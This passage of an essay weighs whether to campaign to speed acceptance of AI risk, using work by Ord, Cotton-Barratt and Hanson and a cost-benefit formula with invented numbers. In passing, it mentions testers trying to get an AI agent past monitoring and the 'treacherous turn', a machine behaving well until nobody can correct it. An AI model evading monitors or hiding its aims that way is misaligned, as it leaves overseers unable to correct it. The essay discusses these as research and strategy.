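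In philosophical work from 2025 and 2026, Thorstad and Tarsney both question how much instrumental convergence can predict. Their work is useful because readers can follow the reasoning step by step without knowing who agrees with it.

Finally, some evidence concerns the safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has warned about the state of alignment and monitoring. His warning is an expert's opinion, though he is unusually well informed and it doesn't obviously benefit his employer. If outside testers tried to get an AI agent past OpenAI's monitoring and published how often they succeeded, everyone else could judge whether he was right.

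## When is it worth speeding acceptance?

Researchers will keep testing AI systems whether or not anyone campaigns, and their results will persuade some people who now doubt the danger. Someone who already believes a warning can therefore campaign now or wait for better evidence. Earlier acceptance gives researchers and governments more years to prepare. But a campaign costs money, makes its backers look foolish if they are wrong, and may interest people who want to build the dangerous technology themselves.

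### Early work and late work

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), asked how the value of work on a distant danger depends on when people do it. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing what form a danger will take when it is still far in the future. Suppose a researcher spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer. It may turn out that AI was not the biggest danger, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. In any of these cases, she would have achieved more by waiting until she knew more.

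Ord describes several effects that favour starting early. Course setting means working out which problem to tackle. It matters most at the beginning, because a group working on the wrong problem loses more the longer it continues. Self-improvement means gaining a lasting ability, such as a degree or political influence, which is useful for longer if you gain it sooner. Growth means using work now to obtain more work later. Ord thought an hour spent building a young movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work.

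The last effect, serial depth, applies when people have to finish one step before they can start the next. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are, and some deep research may be similar. Ord was least sure of this effect because the examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most.

He guessed that specific research on a distant danger could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while early work on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much. But he made an exception for early technical research that gives a subject enough academic credibility to attract many more researchers. On this view, speeding acceptance is one of the main reasons to do technical work early, even if most of the results prove useless.

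Will MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded a charity with Ord, took part in the seminars on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013. In March 2025 he said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had found them "pie-in-the-sky" and expected them to have little impact. He now thinks he was wrong, because the book has strongly influenced how people discuss AI. That supports Ord's exception, but it doesn't show that anyone at the seminars solved a technical problem ahead of time.

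### Work when nobody knows the date

Ord expected most of the danger from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) considered what follows if nobody can be confident about the timing. He compared work on two problems: S, making AI safe if human-level AI arrives soon, within 20 years, and L, making it safe if it arrives later, in the following 50 years.

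The value *v* of a little extra work on either problem is the probability *p* of facing it times the probability that the extra work solves it. Nobody has much idea how hard the problems are, so Cotton-Barratt assumes that every doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of success. A little extra work then adds an amount proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is all the work people will do before they need a solution. One more researcher makes a team of ten 10 percent bigger, but a team of a hundred only 1 percent bigger. A last factor, *n*, measures how relevant today's work will be, to allow for nearsightedness. Dividing the value of work on S by the value of work on L gives:

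v(S) ÷ v(L) = [p(S) ÷ p(L)] × [n(S) ÷ n(L)] × [r(L) ÷ r(S)]

Cotton-Barratt asked his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive soon as later, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant if it arrived soon, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work was about three times as valuable when aimed at AI arriving soon, even though that was less likely. Only people already working, or about to start, could do anything about AI that arrived in 2030, while several generations of researchers could work on AI that arrived in 2070.

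This first model assumes that work done today attracts no further work. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes instead that raising the total work by 1 percent keeps it 1 percent higher from then on. The result then depends on the amount of past work instead of the amount still to come. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much past work, and 0.22 × 3 is about 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable.

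He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two. Both results depend heavily on the assumption about doubling and on a few guesses that varied widely. In the first model, multiplying the lowest guesses gives a ratio of 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153.

The idea that extra help matters most where help is scarce holds up better under this uncertainty than any of the numbers do. Early arrival, the unlikely scenario, also became much more likely. The median answer of 0.22 implied a chance of about 18 percent that AI would arrive in the early period, if it arrived in either. *Broad timelines* (Ord, 2026) cites estimates by Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. Those estimates implied a 63 percent chance that AI would transform the world by the end of the next US presidential term, in January 2033.

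*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a later model from the Center on Long-Term Risk, also supports spending faster. Timing matters less in the model when AGI is expected later. If the problem is of medium difficulty, the best schedule does 39 percent better than a constant low rate of spending when the median forecast for AGI is 2030, but only 12 percent better when it is 2050. The model accounts poorly for research by outsiders, which matters most for the later dates.

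### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, used to share a blog with Yudkowsky and has argued with him about AI since before 2010. In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that AI would deserve a lot of effort at some point but that it was probably too soon.

One reason to wait is that people will know more later. Hanson asks us to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to start a research field on nuclear war or social media addiction. They would have had no idea what to study. He also argues that useful safety work needs a concrete design. Engineers check a nuclear plant by going through the plans and asking what happens if a pipe bursts or a strut breaks, which they can't do with an abstract idea of a power source.

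His other reason is that resources grow if you save them. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, an essay from 2022, he writes that money invested now, instead of spent on analysis, will pay for far more analysis later. At a return of 5 percent a year after inflation, it would double in about 14 years. Ord also counts investment as a form of growth, and he and Hanson agree that most specific research should come late. But Ord wanted to build the field early, while Hanson thought it was much too soon even for that.

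Hanson thinks between ten and a hundred people should keep thinking about the danger from advanced AI, partly so that someone competent can say when the time has come for more. He also suggests a system for tracking AI's progress, so that everyone else would know when to start.

He worries that too many people are talking about the danger too soon. Enthusiasts have said for 50 years that it's time to colonise space, so people may not believe it when the time does come. Even if a hundred careful experts say that a risk is small but worth studying, they can't control what 100,000 fans say.

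Hanson's case depends on progress being gradual rather than "lumpy", his word for progress that comes in a few big jumps. If human-level AI were 200 years away on average but could arrive in one jump at any time, there would be a half-percent chance of it every year, and he accepts that this would justify acting now. If it has to come through many small improvements, and researchers are only partway there, the chance in the next few years is far lower. He says examples of single innovations that hugely improved a system would change his mind.

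His case would also fail if progress were gradual but fast. Warning signs help only if people have time to respond, and training researchers or negotiating a treaty can take years. And it would fail if the danger did not appear on a small scale first. Hanson points out that a taxi firm would quickly notice if its scheduling AI stopped sending cars, and would replace it. But the firm would have no such warning of what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which a machine behaves well until nobody can correct it.

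Hanson expected human-level AI to take at least a century, which now looks far too long. The concrete systems he wanted to wait for have also arrived. *Have we already lost?* (2026), an essay from within the AI safety community, notes that most demonstrations of risk in 2024 were academic, such as tricking a model into misbehaving. By April 2026, Anthropic was holding back its Mythos model because people could use it to exploit weaknesses in software.

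Hanson was closer to the truth about lumpiness, since the leading companies' systems have improved in many steps and none has left the rest far behind. But gradual progress didn't leave much time. Only seven years passed between his interview and 2026, while the successful technology fields that Snodin and Kinniment studied took a median of 18 years to become self-sustaining. Hanson's rule is to build a field just before you need it. If AI safety is similar to those fields, and people needed it by 2026, they had to start building it in about 2008.

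### Putting the costs and benefits together

The considerations above fit into one expression. It is the author's own illustration, and neither Ord, Cotton-Barratt nor Hanson uses it:

N = q(t·u·v − h) − (1 − q)c − k

N is the net value of a campaign to speed acceptance, and the campaign is worthwhile if N is above zero. The other letters mean:

- *q*: the chance that the risk is real
- *t*: the number of years by which the campaign brings acceptance forward
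- *u*: the share of the early work that proves useful
- *v*: the value of a year's work, if all of it is useful
- *h*: the harm from hastening the technology
- *c*: the cost of a false alarm
- *k*: the cost of the campaign itself

Everything except *q*, *t* and *u* has to be in the same unit, such as the value of a fixed reduction in the danger. With the invented numbers q = 0.2, t = 5, u = 0.3, v = 100, h = 50, c = 10 and k = 5, the early work is worth 5 × 0.3 × 100 = 150 if the risk is real. Subtracting 50 for hastening leaves 100, and a 20 percent chance of 100 is worth 20. The expected loss from a false alarm is 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the campaign subtracts another 5, so N is 20 − 8 − 5 = 7.

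Modest changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer. The same campaign does more harm than good if *h* is above 85 instead of 50, if the campaign gains fewer than about 3.8 years, or if less than 23 percent of the early work proves useful. Nobody could have estimated any of these so precisely in advance for AI, and the historical record is still too thin to show whether the early warnings hastened the technology by months or by years.

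Rearranging the expression shows what a campaign needs to achieve:

t·u·v > h + [(1 − q)c + k] ÷ q

With the invented numbers, the right-hand side is 115, so the early work has to be worth more than that. If *q* falls to 0.05, it has to be worth more than 340, because a much smaller chance of doing any good has to justify the burdens of the campaign and the likely false alarm. The harm from hastening AI isn't divided by *q*, so if *h* is larger than *t·u·v*, the campaign is a mistake even for someone who is certain that the danger is real. Being more confident in a warning therefore doesn't answer the objection that spreading it will help people build what it warns about.

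So the case for speeding acceptance is stronger when experts would probably take many more years to come round on their own, for instance because each is embarrassed to raise the subject. There should also be useful work that doesn't depend on details nobody knows yet, and few people should already be doing it, since *v* is highest in Cotton-Barratt's model when total effort is low. Finally, the warning should contain nothing that makes potential builders want to build.

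Patience is better if researchers have no systems to study, if decisive evidence is coming soon anyway, or if the most exciting part of the warning is how powerful the technology would be. It is also better if people would respond drastically to a false alarm. Fear of overpopulation contributed to forced sterilisations, a much greater harm than Ehrlich's embarrassment.

The expression treats *t* and *u* as separate, though the earliest years gained usually have the least useful work. It also counts the harm from a false alarm, *c*, only when the risk isn't real, but Hanson feared that people who have heard a true warning too early will ignore it when it matters. So *c* may also apply to a campaign about a real but distant danger.

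It also leaves out the option of investigating first. Suppose a study costs 1, takes a year, and reveals for certain whether the risk is real. The campaigners then go ahead only if it is real, and have four years to gain instead of five. N is then 0.2 × (4 × 0.3 × 100 − 50 − 5) − 1 = 12, which is better than the 7 they would get by starting at once. No real study is that conclusive, and a study of AI couldn't be, because the full test would require a superintelligence. But a year of checking may be worthwhile where a danger depends on known biology or chemistry.

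### Quiet persuasion and public campaigns

Talking privately with a few hundred specialists costs much less than a national campaign, and if the warning proves wrong, few people will remember it. *How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), a guide for the effective altruism movement, distinguishes publicity, which makes more people aware of a cause, from advocacy, which reaches fewer people but makes them view it more favourably.

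Publicity is valuable if a movement will reach a certain size whatever anyone does. Cotton-Barratt calculates the benefit as (eventual size − current size) × the time gained. If a movement has 10,000 people, gains 10 a day and will eventually have 100,000, recruiting 10 extra people brings its growth forward by a day. That is worth a day's work from 90,000 people, or about 25 years of work per recruit.

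The answer changes if publicity also puts people off for good. Suppose the movement would eventually reach a million people, and a controversial stunt brings in 300 recruits, a month's growth, but permanently alienates 1 percent of those who might have joined. Growing a month sooner adds about 82,000 years of work, but going without those 10,000 people for twenty years loses 200,000. This is a reason to win over respected people first, so that most others hear about the cause from someone they trust.

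*Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements* found a similar trade-off in three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Extreme tactics drew attention, but people who read about them identified less with the movement and supported it less. Yet activists expected such tactics to win support. Most campaigns about AI are much milder, so the experiments give reason for caution about extreme tactics, not about publicity in general.

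Cotton-Barratt's calculations assume that existing members of a movement bring in most of the new ones. He points out that if an outside event brings in most of them instead, recruiting people early has much less effect in the long run. The release of ChatGPT was such an event for AI. Anyone who estimates *t* from membership growth before such an event will probably overestimate *t*.

Quiet persuasion isn't always safe, either. Szilárd's letter to Roosevelt was private, and DeepMind found its first big investor at a conference for people who already took advanced AI seriously. The harm from speeding acceptance depends more on whether the audience includes someone who can and wants to build the technology than on how many people hear the warning. Biologists who could check a danger are a better first audience than investors looking for the next important technology.

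Private conversations are less useful once the main thing missing is a law. Legislators seldom pass a law that no voter has heard of, so a public campaign may be the only way to get one. How much harm a false alarm does then depends partly on how the campaign words its warning. Ord (2026) thinks most people hear a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened. He expects this to happen to *AI 2027*, which its authors meant as an illustration but many news outlets reported as a firm prediction. He would tell the public that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

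### AI in 2010, AI in late 2026, and a new risk

The next table applies the expression to several cases. All the numbers are invented, and *v* is 100 throughout.

| Case | q | t | u | h | c | k | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in 2010, quiet persuasion of researchers | 0.2 | 3 | 0.15 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 2.4 |
| AI in 2010, public campaign | 0.2 | 5 | 0.15 | 100 | 10 | 5 | −18 |
| AI in late 2026, public campaign | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 4.5 |
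| New risk, quiet investigation | 0.05 | 10 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 6.6 |
| New risk, public campaign | 0.05 | 10 | 0.2 | 60 | 10 | 5 | −7.5 |

In 2010 there were many years to gain, but *u* is low because researchers had few systems to study and much of the early theory assumed a kind of machine that nobody went on to build. The harm from hastening could have been large, because few investors would pay for AGI and a single wealthy convert made a difference. A public campaign about how powerful AGI would be could easily have produced another DeepMind. With these numbers, such a campaign fails at any value of *q*, since the early work is worth 75 and the harm from hastening is 100. Paying a few researchers and talking patiently with computer scientists would have done slightly more good than harm. Hanson recommended roughly this small core, though he would probably have chosen a lower *q*.

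A reader who thinks the warnings barely hastened AI can set *h* at 10 for the public campaign, which makes N exactly zero. The early work is worth 15 on average, and the losses from the hastening (2), the false alarm (8) and the campaign itself (5) also total 15. Even on that assumption, there was little reason to campaign publicly in 2010.

By late 2026 most of the terms have changed. Researchers can test safeguards on the systems that companies actually use, so *u* is much higher. Companies already spend enormous sums on AI, so another warning will alert almost no one to its value, though it could still make rival governments hurry. The probability that the risk is real should also be somewhat higher, because people have now built very capable machines, which many had doubted was possible.

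Leading AI scientists have already accepted the concern as legitimate, so persuading more of them would save almost no time. Governments are further behind. In early 2026 Bengio told Transformer that the evidence "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Given the numbers in the table, a public campaign is worthwhile only if it brings government action forward by at least nine months. That may be impossible if the decisive moment is only a year away, because legislators have to write a law and officials have to set up whatever it requires.

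Forecasters disagree about how soon transformative AI will arrive. Kokotajlo's estimates favour the next few years, but they leave a 24 percent chance that AI will not transform the world until after January 2037. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord said that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. Individuals can also change their minds quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought in October 2025 that AI agents needed another ten years of work. Two months later, he tried some new ones and felt more behind as a programmer than ever.

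Given this uncertainty, Ord recommends dividing the work between early and late scenarios. He warns that people who wait until forecasters agree will probably still be waiting when transformative AI arrives. He also thinks slow projects can be worthwhile. In March 2026 he gave transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80 percent of its value. A commenter on his essay argues that most people should still plan for early arrival, because the danger is greatest and the work most neglected in that scenario, and because hurried work remains useful if AI arrives later. On speeding acceptance, the commenter seems right about governments, since they can amend a law passed too early, but a law passed after the decisive moment is worthless. Training new researchers is better suited to the slower scenario.

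A newly noticed risk with few researchers resembles AI in 2010 in some ways, but the case for speeding its acceptance can be stronger. The chance that the risk is real may be low (the table uses 5 percent), but the first few people to work on a neglected problem add a lot, and the field may gain ten years. Cotton-Barratt thought that attention to speculative dangers was growing slowly mainly because there was so little credible work on them. He recommended choosing early projects partly for how clearly they show that something can be done, even if other projects would have a larger direct effect.

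A public campaign about the same risk would be a poor choice, because the campaigners would be asking people to worry about something that is 95 percent likely to be a false alarm, and they might give ideas to someone who wants to cause harm. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria did better by looking for reasons not to worry before they published. If a group like that finds a good reason, it will have spent a little money without frightening anyone.
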